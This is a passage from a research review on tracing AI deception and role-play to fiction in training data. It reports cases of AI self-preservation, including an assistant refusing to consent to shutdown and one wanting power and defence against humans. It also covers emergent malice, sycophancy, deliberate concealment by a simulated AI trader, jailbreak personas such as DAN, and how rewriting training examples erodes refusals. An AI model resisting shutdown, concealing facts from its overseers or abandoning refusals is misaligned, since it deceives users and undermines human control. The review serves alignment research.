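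The tests also favour methods based on similarity, because they count an example as influential if it shares the query's label, and examples with similar representations tend to share labels. But Li and colleagues also trained new models on the examples each method selected. On the emotion and grammar tasks, the examples chosen by influence produced worse models than those chosen by similarity. Their study did not include EK-FAC and covered only brief fine-tuning, so it left open whether better approximations would work on pretraining.

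### Tests with a known answer

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on pretraining, with a design that a study of genre could copy. They chose a property that a model can learn, such as a grammatical rule, and used software to find the training sentences that contain it. They trained one model on the full corpus and another without those sentences, then kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. They had good evidence that the removed sentences were responsible for the full model's correct answers on these items, so they could check whether influence functions identified those sentences.

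The models used the GPT-2 design from 2019 and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each test item was a pair of sentences that differed only in the property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one, which cancels much of what the two versions share. The table shows the percentage of the top ten results that contained the property for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

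| Correct and incorrect version | Test items | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

Apart from keyword search, K-FAC did best on every rule, but its success rate ranged from 30% to 86%. An ordinary keyword search found relevant sentences 100% of the time for the rule about "himself" and "herself". It roughly equalled K-FAC on word order in questions and did worse on the other two rules.

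Facts, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital, were harder to trace. In a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both the city and the country. In a model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% did. TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC on these facts. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top results mentioned only one of the two. Filtering out the relevant sentences reduced accuracy on facts that the corpus supported only from 18.8% to 15.1% in the first model and from 20.5% to 17.3% in the second, but it reduced accuracy on "himself" and "herself" from 75% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

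Many of the apparent misses were still relevant. A model could learn something about "the boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee", which contains no reflexive pronoun. For that rule, models trained on less text had a higher share of direct matches in their top ten, while the larger models drew more on related constructions. For the other rules, the amount of training text made only a modest difference. A skill such as deception probably depends much more on indirect evidence. Even a passage without lies, such as one where a character misunderstands a letter, could help a model learn to write a liar.

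Group averages were more encouraging than the top-ten lists. In the large majority of combinations of rule, method and corpus size, sentences with the property scored higher on average than sentences without it. This result is more relevant to a study of genre, which would compare averages or totals. The exceptions included K-FAC on the rule about reflexive pronouns, so even the best method can fail on averages.

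For some rules, such as those for "himself" and "anymore", ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough, and the paired sentences were essential. This matters because a study that traces a model's lies without comparing them with truthful answers has only that single-sentence score.

Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that plausibly depend on particular sentences, so their tests are easier than tracing persuasion or impersonation to fiction. They also used one architecture and one random seed, and searched a sample of about 5 million sentences. Larger models may behave differently, since Grosse and colleagues found that as models grow, the most influential training text is more closely related in meaning to the output.

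### Tracing a concept instead of a sentence

A single lie contains a lot besides lying. It has a subject, a setting and a particular choice of words, and all of these affect its gradient. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore replace the query with an internal concept. Researchers can often find a direction v in a model's internal activity that becomes more active when the model shows some trait. If a(x) is the activity at one layer when the model processes text x, the strength of the concept is

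$$f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x)$$

Kowal and colleagues replace the query's gradient with the gradient of this quantity and keep the inverse Hessian, which they approximate with EK-FAC. The score then estimates how much a training example strengthens the trait, rather than how much it raises the probability of certain words.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on four datasets in which half of the examples were harmless and half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong arithmetic. Such training can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. The researchers then ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" direction, removed the highest-ranked ones, trained the model again, and had another model rate its answers for evil from 0 to 100.

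Removing the top-ranked examples substantially lowered the ratings on every dataset, and Concept Influence worked better for this than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make the model more evil than training on all of them. For insecure code, the score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times as high after training on the selected subset. Concept Influence also beat ordinary influence functions when the trait was sycophancy, but a simpler method did even better on two of the datasets. The simpler method measures how much further a training answer moves the model's activity along v than the model's own answer would.

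The simplest method uses no gradients and measures how active the concept is while the model processes each example. It took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. It sometimes failed completely on the wrong arithmetic data, which looks nothing like evil conversation, but it gave the best result of all the methods on a real dataset of conversations with assistants. Training on the 5% of examples it ranked safest raised the score for following instructions from 38 to 67, the same as training on the full dataset, but with an evil score of 0.8 instead of 2.3.

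Kowal and colleagues also added up influence over groups of documents, as a study of genre would need to do. They formed the groups with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activity into separate features. Their test query was a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions gave the highest totals to groups about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. Concept Influence ranked groups about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime highly, and removing its top groups changed the model's behaviour more than removing those from ordinary influence functions.

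This is good evidence that a query's incidental content can distort the results of ordinary influence functions and that using a concept can reduce the problem. It does not show that the method would detect genre. The groups in the example are defined by subject, and the automatic groupings of web pages by Wettig and colleagues also matched topic far better than format. The bad examples made up half of each dataset, while fiction is at most a few per cent of a modern corpus. The choice of concept can also introduce bias. If researchers find a "deception" direction by having a model write scenes about liars, the direction may partly represent fiction, and novels would then score highly regardless of what the model had learned from them.

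### Acting on the scores

A high score is useful to a developer only if changing the high-scoring data changes the model more than changing other data would. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this by comparing influential examples with random ones. Their main test measured whether a model declines to answer questions that have no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world. They fine-tuned four open models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, used EK-FAC to rank the training examples and selected the top and bottom 2.5%. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their answers, and retrained each model from the same starting point with the data in the same order.

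Deleting and doubling examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted, and changing the strength of the weighting didn't help. Rewriting the answers worked much better. Rewriting them to decline made the models decline more often, and rewriting them to respond made the models decline less often. These effects were larger and lasted longer than those of rewriting random examples.

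The researchers repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using a 7-billion-parameter model. On HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, the original model scored 0.841, where higher is safer. Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal most strongly lowered the score to 0.825, a smaller drop than deleting random examples caused (to 0.806). But rewriting the answers in those same influential examples to comply with the requests lowered the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 when random examples were rewritten. The difference was much smaller on WildJailbreak, which disguises its harmful requests. There, rewriting lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.334 for influential examples and to 0.346 for random ones.

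Filtering deletes documents, so these results make a high influence score weaker evidence that filtering would help. Even if attribution showed that novels strongly influenced a model's lies, deleting the most influential novels might change very little. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) also argues that the examples that influenced a model most in the past need not be the best ones to show it next, and that the distinctive value of attribution is explanation. However, Luo and colleagues deleted only a small part of a fine-tuning dataset. Removing all fiction from pretraining would be a far larger change, and would also remove the duplicates that can make any one document unnecessary.

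Because rewriting worked, researchers could also use it to compare stories with plain reports, using novels already in the corpus. They could rewrite influential passages as reports and check whether the model's skill at deception drops more than it does when they rewrite random passages.

### What a sound study of genre would need

The corpus would have to be open. It would also need labels for form that are independent of topic and a separate label for scripts, which existing classifiers lack. The queries should come in pairs that share a speaker, situation and layout, with a lie in one and a truthful answer in the other. Researchers should repeat each pair as a scene, an email, a chat and a passage of prose, so that scripts don't score highly just because the queries look like scripts.

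Researchers should score a random sample of equal-length passages from each genre, then multiply the average score by the number of such passages in the corpus. Because a few passages have very large scores, the sample must be big and the results need error margins. Researchers should report positive and negative influence separately, since a total near zero could hide strong effects in both directions. They should also compare the results with those from keyword search and similarity of representations, which have often matched or beaten influence functions.

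Researchers could test whether influence functions can detect genre at all by inventing a distinctive persuasion trick and planting it in training data. They would add it to the plays in one corpus and to the forum threads in another, keep the wording and subject matter as similar as possible, and train a model on each corpus. Influence functions should trace the trick to plays in the first model and to threads in the second. If they can't, a low score for fiction in the real corpus isn't evidence that fiction had little influence.

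The final check is to retrain the model with different text removed. One version would be trained without the highest-scoring fiction, another without the same amount of random fiction, and a third without the same amount of other text, with several random seeds for each. Researchers should measure deception or persuasion in the models' behaviour, not just the probability of the original queries. To compare pretraining with later training, they would also have to score the post-training data.

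Model size is the main obstacle. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised processor) for models of at most 356 million parameters, which a university can afford. Researchers can test whether models that small have learned a grammatical rule, but the models are unlikely to persuade anyone or keep up a lie through a conversation. Researchers could instead start from a partly trained version of a more capable open model and vary only the last stretch of its pretraining. That would take much less computation than training from scratch, but it would measure only what more fiction adds to a model already trained on a great deal of it.

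## What tracing has found about role-play and deception

To show that novels taught a model to deceive, researchers would have to establish that training on the novels formed a representation inside the model and that this representation produces the deception. Influence functions estimate the effect of a document on an output without examining the model's internal representations. Studies of those representations can test whether one produces deception by strengthening or weakening it and observing how the behaviour changes. They don't establish whether novels formed the representation unless the researchers also change the training text, and none of the studies below compared models trained with and without fiction.

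### An assistant that refuses to be shut down

Grosse and colleagues were the first to trace role-play with influence functions. An early version of Anthropic's assistant had sometimes spoken like a misaligned AI, and they traced three of its answers:

- *Shutdown*: the user says that an experiment is over and asks whether the assistant consents to being shut down. It refuses, because it enjoys "living and learning".
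- *Paperclips*: the user asks for a plan to make a large number of paperclips and tells the assistant to think like a superintelligent agent with a goal. Its plan includes defending the factory against attempts to stop production.
- *Superintelligent*: the user only asks what the assistant's goals are. It answers that it wants to become superintelligent, gain power and defend itself against humans.

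For each answer, the researchers scored at least 10 million training sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. They treated a sequence as probably spurious if nearly all of its influence came from a few tokens, but they did not establish whether such results were errors.

They studied four models, and their published examples mostly compare the smallest with the largest.

| Answer traced | Influential text, 810 million parameters | Influential text, 52 billion parameters |
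|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | A history of Anglican bishops in America; a report on Israeli coalition politics | A scene with the spaceship computer HAL; a story about a man dying of thirst |
| Paperclips | The word "paper" repeated hundreds of times | An essay on a video game about making paperclips |
| Superintelligent | Tips for running a Minecraft server | An article about a coffee-fetching robot that disables its off switch |

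In the small model's column, all ten top sequences for shutdown contain phrases from the exchange, such as "continue existing" or "as long as", but otherwise have little to do with it. One is a string of spam comments about cannabis oil. In the large model's column, the top sequences share few words with the answer but often share its theme. The man dying of thirst, for example, wants to go on living, though he is not an AI facing shutdown. Grosse and colleagues found no near-copies of the answers in the training data, so they concluded that the model was imitating at an abstract level.

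If researchers had traced only the small model, they would have concluded that an AI's plea for its life comes from spam and text about church history, so experiments that use small models to save compute may not settle the question.

### Genre or topic

Grosse and colleagues describe the influential text for the shutdown answer as largely science fiction in which an AI behaves like a living being. They report that the influential text for the other two answers was almost all articles about the catastrophic risks of powerful AI. These results could be cited both for and against the fiction account.

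The published passages are more varied than these descriptions suggest. Three of the ten shutdown passages for the large model are science fiction. In the first, from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*, HAL's human companions are about to leave. In another, an alien discusses whether to let humanity survive, and in the third, a household AI called Joe refuses to unlock the front door for its owner. The story about the man dying of thirst is also prose fiction. Two more passages are invented conversations, one between geometric shapes and one in a comment thread where somebody plays a machine from space. The other four are stock replies for a chatbot, an attack on a US intelligence report, an account of a truck sale that ended in an insurance claim, and an argument about bodily autonomy followed by an appeal for a prisoner's release. The argument about bodily autonomy centers on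 consent, a word the assistant also uses.

None of the five published passages for paperclips is a story. One is an essay that uses paperclips to explain why an AI with almost any goal would try to gain power. Another warns that a self-aware AI might hide its abilities until humans could no longer stop it. The other three are the essay on the video game, a philosophical paper on whether we live in a simulation, and an interview about abolishing suffering. The published evidence for the superintelligent answer is one passage per model.

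Topic explains this pattern at least as well as genre. Most writing about a machine pleading for its life is fiction, while most writing about paperclip factories consuming the world is in essays. A model that learned equally from every genre would still draw on stories for the first topic and essays for the second. The passage about concealed abilities fits the fiction account especially poorly, because it describes a strategy of deception in expository prose.

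The form of the answers could also have affected the rankings. The shutdown answer is an emotional first-person speech, like a line of dialogue, and the paperclips answer is a bulleted plan. Both answers have speaker labels. A separate search, limited to documents that shared distinctive words with the shutdown exchange, ranked a nonfiction personal account of chronic illness first. The account is laid out like a script, with lines for Body, Brain and Bowels.

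Word order creates another problem. Grosse and colleagues found that a training sequence has much influence only if the phrases related to the prompt come before those related to the answer. When they reversed the order of English and Chinese sentences in one training passage, its influence on an English-to-Chinese translation fell from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Chinese text alone. They caution that this may be a limitation of influence functions rather than of training. If so, influence scores could favour fiction over news reports and court opinions, even if the model learns just as much from them, because a novel usually presents a situation before a character's response, while a report or opinion often states the outcome first.

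### A small effect from each of many documents

An influence score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a document would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. In the small model, the page that repeats "paper" scores 0.910, which would make the paperclips answer about two and a half times as likely. In the large model, the passage about an AI that conceals its abilities scores 0.075, which would make the answer about 8% more likely. Among the scores the researchers plotted for eight queries in the large model, few were above 0.1 and none exceeded 1.

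The influence was therefore spread over many documents, but unevenly. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The published top ten sequences are only one in a million of those searched, and D can't be calculated from them because the researchers published neither genre totals nor each genre's share of the corpus. Those totals would be hard to estimate from a sample, because the highest scores for the shutdown query follow a power law so heavy-tailed that the fitted curve has an infinite standard deviation.

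Grosse and colleagues also asked whether the answers came from imitation or from planning. If the assistant had reasoned that shutdown would interfere with its aims, they would have expected some of the most influential documents to involve complex plans, but they found none that did. They call this weak evidence against planning, because a general planning skill could come from so many documents that none would rank highly.

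The study provides little evidence about deception. The assistant states its bad intentions openly in all three answers, so this is role-play without deceit. The models studied were smaller than the assistant that wrote the answers. Because the study traced only pretraining, Grosse and colleagues interpret their results as showing how the assistant became able to give such answers, not why it gave them.

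### A feature for toxic characters

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied the problem by examining the model's internals. Like Kowal and colleagues, they trained models on narrow kinds of bad answers, and the models became malicious in general. After they trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, its suggestions to a user who asked for quick ways to make money included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

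Their method had four steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity as it processed some of its pretraining data. This split the activity in the model's middle layer into 2.1 million features.
2. They measured each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after the bad training, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had increased most.
3. They *steered* the model with each of these features, adding the feature's direction to the model's activity while it wrote. They selected the ten that most strongly controlled misbehaviour. Adding them made the original model malicious, and subtracting them made the badly trained models less so.
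4. To interpret the ten features, they looked for the text that activated each one most, searching a public collection of web pages and another of chatbot conversations.

The feature with the strongest effect, named the *toxic persona*, was most active on toxic speech by "morally questionable characters". It was also very active on prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards by giving it a character to play. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. In the experiments, the feature's activity perfectly separated the malicious models from the others.

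This is strong evidence for the second link, because the behaviour changed when the researchers changed the feature. The first link is much less certain. A "morally questionable character" may be a villain in a novel or a real person quoted in a history book, and the model could have learned the feature from either. The web pages used to interpret the feature came from a different collection than the text used to train the autoencoder. Ranking those pages shows which text most activates the feature in the trained model, not which text the model learned it from.

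The other nine features offer some support for fiction. The researchers describe four of the ten in terms of fiction:

- sarcasm in fan fiction and comic banter
- conflict in fan fiction
- a mixture of fiction and narration
- understatement in fictional narratives

The rest include sarcastic bad advice, satire in reported speech, descriptions of what not to do, and scathing reviews. The four out of ten that mention fiction don't show that fiction has an outsized influence, even though creative writing makes up only 1.9% of the web corpus that Wettig and colleagues classified. A proportion of features is not a proportion of influence, and the comparison lacks a baseline. If 40% of all 2.1 million features would also receive a description that mentions fiction, four out of ten is what we would expect from features picked at random.

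Some of the characters clearly came from sources other than novels. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward models for wrong answers, and read the reasoning those models wrote before answering. It included references to a "bad boy persona", "AntiGPT" and "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now". DAN comes from prompts that people write to get around a chatbot's rules.

Steering GPT-4o toward the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make its answers less accurate. Its answers did become less accurate when it was steered with the feature for satire in reported speech. Researchers looking for the source of a model's false statements could therefore be misled if they look only for text about villains.

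The reinforcement learning experiments suggest that models learn much of what they need for malicious behavior during pretraining. A reward is only a number and carries far less information than an example answer, yet rewarding bad advice still produced broad malice. Wang and colleagues suggest that such rewards may draw on a representation the model already has. A model that had become malicious from training on insecure code was also almost entirely back to normal after only 35 training steps on correct code. Changes this fast look like changes in which character the model tends to produce, rather than in its ability to produce one.

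### Persona directions early in pretraining

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for when four traits appear during pretraining: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. They used 17 checkpoints, or saved versions, from the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Evil is the most relevant trait here because their definition includes manipulating people through deception.

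A base model does not reliably follow instructions, so they gave it the start of a text to continue. One version described a man called Alex who intends to cause harm, and then began a sentence about what he would do if he found his neighbour's wallet. Another version described a harmless Alex. They generated 100 continuations for each trait, and another model judged whether each was coherent and showed the intended character. They kept those that passed, averaged the model's internal activity over each set, and subtracted:

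$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

Here h̄⁺ is the average activity for the evil Alex and h̄⁻ the average for the harmless one. The difference v is the *persona vector*. To test it, they added it to the activity h at one layer while the model answered new questions:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Dividing by the length of v leaves only its direction. The number μ is the typical size of the activity at that layer, and c sets the strength of the push. If the answers became more evil, the direction had a causal effect on the trait.

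Directions that worked appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, but the method fails on checkpoints that cannot yet write coherently. The evil trait reached nearly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Early directions also worked on the finished assistant, although their cosine similarity with the final ones was only about 0.3. Results were broadly similar for a second model, Apertus, whose earliest available checkpoint was 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

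These results count against the idea that post-training creates such characters from nothing, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the characters come from fiction or other writing. The first 0.22% of Olmo's pretraining is roughly 13 billion tokens. If about 1.4% of that was fiction, which is the rough estimate given earlier for the whole mix, the model had processed about 180 million tokens of fiction, or more than a thousand novels' worth. It could have learned what a villain is like from that fiction or from the far larger amount of other text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that evil appears early because it is simple and ubiquitous online, but they did not measure how common it was in the data. They leave the question of which data form these directions to future work.

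They did test whether the form of the prompt matters. They found the evil direction separately from a description of Alex, a dialogue and a narrated scene, then tested each direction on all three forms. The table shows how many points each direction added to the evil rating, which runs from 0 to 100.

| Direction found from | Tested on description | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration |
|---|---|---|---|
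| Description | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogue | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Narration | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

Only the effect of the dialogue direction on narration was not statistically significant. The narration direction worked better on dialogue than the dialogue direction did. The model apparently represents evil in a way that carries over between stories, scripts and plain descriptions. A trait learned from one genre would then be available in the others, which makes it harder to infer from the representation which genre it came from.

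### When models learn to give way

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is a well-studied case of a model abandoning its own answer for social reasons, though it is not the same as lying. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tracks it across 741 checkpoints of 30 open models, 504 of them from pretraining.

Each test began with a short confession, such as a narrator admitting to putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint started from the same position. The user then voiced the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark. Models often changed their verdict without any pressure, so the researchers measured how much more often they did so after the opinion than after the neutral remark.

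Most models already gave way before post-training, but the behaviour appeared at different points in training. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the measure rose from 0.24 to 0.59 in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when the data began to include instructions. In K2-Horizon, another open model, the behaviour was present at the first checkpoint tested. In Apertus, the measure stayed low until training on example responses, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27. Post-training as a whole sometimes increased the behaviour and sometimes reduced it, with a median change of 0.11.

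The jump in Olmo is the most specific link between a kind of text and a behaviour in any of these studies, and the text is instruction data, not novels. The link is still only a correlation. Huang and Cai point out that the data, training objective, length of training and model size change together across their checkpoints, so they cannot isolate a cause. The evidence for the link is also weaker because Apertus's score stayed low even though its pretraining data contained instruction-style text.

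The persona vectors also come from Olmo, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a working direction for sycophancy early in its pretraining, long before the jump. The two studies measured different things. Continuing a story about a sycophantic Alex shows that a model can portray the trait, while dropping its own verdict shows a tendency to behave that way. Olmo seems to have acquired much of the ability to portray sycophancy from general text, and much of the tendency towards it later.

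Later training has an even greater effect on which questions a model gives way on. Huang and Cai predicted how strongly a finished model would react to pressure on each question, first using only an earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure. They then added that checkpoint's reactions to pressure and measured how much of the remaining error this removed. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, adding reactions from the checkpoint produced by its own preference training removed 85% of that remaining error. Adding reactions from the most predictive other model trained from the same base removed only 19%.

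Models built from the same base model can respond very differently to the peanut confession. The user's opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's own assistant. Both started from the same Llama base model, so the novels in their pretraining data cannot explain the difference. Models that go straight to reinforcement learning, without first training on example responses, are an exception to this divergence because they keep much more of the base model's pattern.

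### Which lies are worth tracing

Before tracing a lie to its source, researchers need to know that the model did more than produce a false sentence. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates this with a machine that flips two coins. One decides whether it announces that it will trade on inside information, and the other decides whether it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it announces the trade but will not admit to it. The machine does not choose the second statement because of the first, even though together they look like a plan to deceive.

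Shkolnikov separates four mistakes that researchers can make, and tested each on two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6.

A model's later report of a secret choice is not evidence that it made that choice earlier. When models were told to choose one of ten options secretly and later asked which one it was, their answers were spread across all ten. When the instructions specified the secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability. In the first test, the models had not settled on an option, so their differing answers were not changes of story.

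A model's output does not always show its preference, because a partly random process picks each word from the model's probabilities. In questions about an equipment log, the models sometimes gave the false answer even though they had assigned the true one a higher probability. When the sampling settings allowed the false answer, it came up about one time in five.

A model may prefer a false statement without preferring to mislead anyone. To separate the two, Shkolnikov adapted a known test in which an AI trader receives a tip about a merger, trades on it and then has to report to a manager. He varied whether the manager already knew about the tip. When she didn't, Gemma's preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This is good evidence that the possibility of misleading her affected the answer, but the size of the effect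 depended heavily on how he worded the question. When he phrased it negatively, the differences shrank to 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen.

A strategy that looks like the model's own invention may have come from its instructions. One version of the instructions gave the trader a reason to hide the tip, and another also told it to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding this tactic increased the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so a goal and a motive were far from equivalent to an explicit strategy. Some concealment could still occur without an explicit strategy, and Shkolnikov calls pretraining an unresolved source of it. The Secret Hitler games of DeLeeuw and colleagues have the same ambiguity, because the instructions supply both the secret role and the reason to hide it.

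In one of his exploratory results, giving the trader the objective of maximising returns increased Gemma's concealment by 12 points when hiding the tip protected the profits, and by 3 points when hiding it would forfeit them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. A trader who cared only about profit should have become more honest when honesty was more profitable. The models may instead have been playing a greedy trader who is secretive by character. The evidence is tentative, because checks showed that the models did not reliably identify which report would cost money. Even if this interpretation is right, the models need not have learned the part from films, since greedy traders also appear in court records and financial journalism.

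These distinctions would help researchers choose a better query for an influence study. A lie that came from unlucky sampling is a poor query, because the model gave the truth a higher probability. A better query would measure how much more strongly the model favors concealing a fact from a listener who doesn't know it than from one who does. That difference isolates sensitivity to what another person knows, which is the skill Elkins expects fiction to teach. Researchers could then test whether novels influence this difference more than the same number of tokens of court opinions or news.

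## Models trained with and without fiction

Influence scores only estimate how a model would differ without some of its training text. In a *data ablation*, researchers actually train a model without that text and test it against a baseline. *Dolma* (2024) reports ablations of this kind for the Dolma corpus. If nothing else differs between the two models, a reliable difference in behaviour must come from the change in training text. That difference also includes the diffuse effects that influence functions tend to miss.

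Researchers have removed text about AI or hazardous scientific knowledge from training data to measure its effect on models. Two experiments come closest to doing this for fiction, one with small English models and one with larger Norwegian ones, but neither measured persuasion or deception.

### What has to stay the same

Let C be a corpus without its fiction, F the fiction, and R an equal amount of other text that takes its place. Let Y be a score for some behaviour, such as how many points a model's arguments move readers' opinions. The effect of fiction is then

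$$\Delta_R = \bar{Y}(C+F) - \bar{Y}(C+R)$$

where each bar means an average over several training runs. The subscript is there because the answer depends on the replacement text. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on separate kinds of web text. The model trained on opinion pieces averaged 45% across nine benchmarks, and the one trained on advertisements and commercial sites averaged 39%. A researcher who replaced novels with advertisements could easily conclude that novels are valuable, when the real finding was that advertisements are poor training text.

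A comparison of models trained with and without fiction also has to keep the total amount of text the same. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, removed whole sources from the Pile and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on what was left. Books were among the most useful sources for answering questions and among those that contributed most to toxic output. But removing a source leaves a smaller corpus, so part of any drop in performance may come from having less text. The books also included non-fiction.

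Training order matters because a model may learn different things from the same text at different points in training. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) estimated how far individual training examples moved a model towards its final parameters. Across most of the 18 training runs they studied, text about literature contributed relatively more early in training, and text about science and computing contributed more later. Their classifier sorts text by subject, so the result does not show how novels in particular contribute, and a second attribution method did not consistently reproduce the pattern. The result is still a good reason not to compare a model trained on novels first with one trained on them last.

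Both models must be the same size, and even then a result at one size may not hold at another. Chance can also make their scores differ. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, with three random seeds for each combination of corpus and model size. Among models with a billion parameters, the standard deviation across runs on the same corpus could be as high as 2 percentage points on most tasks. A one-point difference between a single pair of models is therefore very weak evidence that fiction had an effect.

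### Wikipedia with and without novels

Roland and So studied fiction with BERT, which fills in a hidden word using the words on both sides of it. They trained two versions from scratch with the same settings, on 2 billion words each. They trained the Wiki Model only on Wikipedia, and the Full Model on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of self-published novels, roughly the mixture used for the original BERT.

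The researchers then hid words one at a time in Wikipedia articles and novels that they had kept out of training. On Wikipedia, the Wiki Model predicted 65% of the hidden words correctly and the Full Model 63%. On novels, the Wiki Model predicted 54% and the Full Model 66%. Training on fiction also typically doubled the probability that the model gave to the right word in a novel, a gain of about one bit per word.

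The Full Model had 500 million fewer words of Wikipedia to learn from. That alone could explain the small loss on Wikipedia, so the loss doesn't show that novels did any harm.

Even on Wikipedia articles, the Full Model did consistently better on a couple of dozen words. Many of them belong to conversation or to descriptions of what people think:

- pronouns, such as "you", "she" and "him"
- modal verbs, such as "could" and "would"
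- words common in dialogue, such as "say", "asks" and "what"
- "know" and "want"

Roland and So point out that a pronoun refers to somebody already introduced, and they take the improvement as a sign that fiction helps a model keep track of a person through a passage. The list also includes "scorer", "eldest" and the pound sign, so not every entry is obviously connected with characters. Names such as "Michelle" and "Ronnie" were among the words on which the Full Model did worst compared with the Wiki Model.

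To generate sentences from the models, Roland and So repeatedly hid random words and let the model replace them until a new sentence formed. They read a sample of fifty. The Wiki Model produced sentences about elections, birds' nests and chart positions. About half of the Full Model's sentences contained dialogue, including one in which a speaker interrupts with "wait. our man died?" Another quarter described a character's thoughts or actions.

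They also looked for the passages in unseen novels where training on fiction had improved prediction most, and took one passage from each of fifty authors. Every passage had more than one character, and nearly all came from a turning point in the plot. In one, a woman in a hospital bed sees her lover clench his jaw and infers that he wants to argue. This is close to what Elkins means when she argues that fiction links people's inner states to their outward behaviour. However, Roland and So don't report how often randomly chosen passages share these features, and scenes with two characters are common in romance novels.

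The experiment is good evidence that novels teach a model to write in characters' voices better than an encyclopaedia does. Roland and So trained only one model of each kind, but a gap of 12 points on novels is too large to attribute to chance. Wikipedia is a weak comparison, though, because it contains very little conversation, while forum threads, interviews and emails are full of words like "you", "would" and "what". If the experiment had used 500 million words of Reddit instead of novels, many of the same words might have improved. The result is equally consistent with models learning characters' voices from fiction and with their learning them from human writing in general.

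The comparison provides no evidence about deception. BERT can't hold a conversation, and neither model was tested on hiding information or persuading a reader. One generated sentence includes the words "i'll pretend to be with you", but a model can write about pretending without being able to mislead anyone. Researchers could still use models this small to test one ability involved in deception. They could hide words in scenes where a character lies, and check whether training on novels makes a model better at predicting what the victim will say while still believing the lie.

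### Adding novels to a Norwegian model

The Mímir project used much larger models. Norwegian publishers had objected to the use of their books in training, and the government asked the National Library of Norway for evidence to help it design a compensation scheme. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The library and two universities first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 40 billion words that excluded the publishers' books and newspapers. They then trained nine copies for another 10,000 steps, each on a different part of the publishers' material. One copy trained on 5.3 billion words of fiction and another on 12.4 billion words of non-fiction.

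The researchers tested the models on 28 tasks grouped into nine skills. The overall score fell by 1.40% after training on fiction and rose by about 3.2% after training on non-fiction books. The table gives the scores by skill, where higher is better.

| Skill | Starting model | With fiction | With non-fiction | With newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 69.5 | 74.2 | 76.3 | 76.6 |
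| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 48.0 | 56.5 | 48.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.3 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 39.7 | 41.1 | 41.6 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 39.9 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 37.8 |
| Norwegian language | 38.3 | 41.2 | 52.5 | 58.2 |
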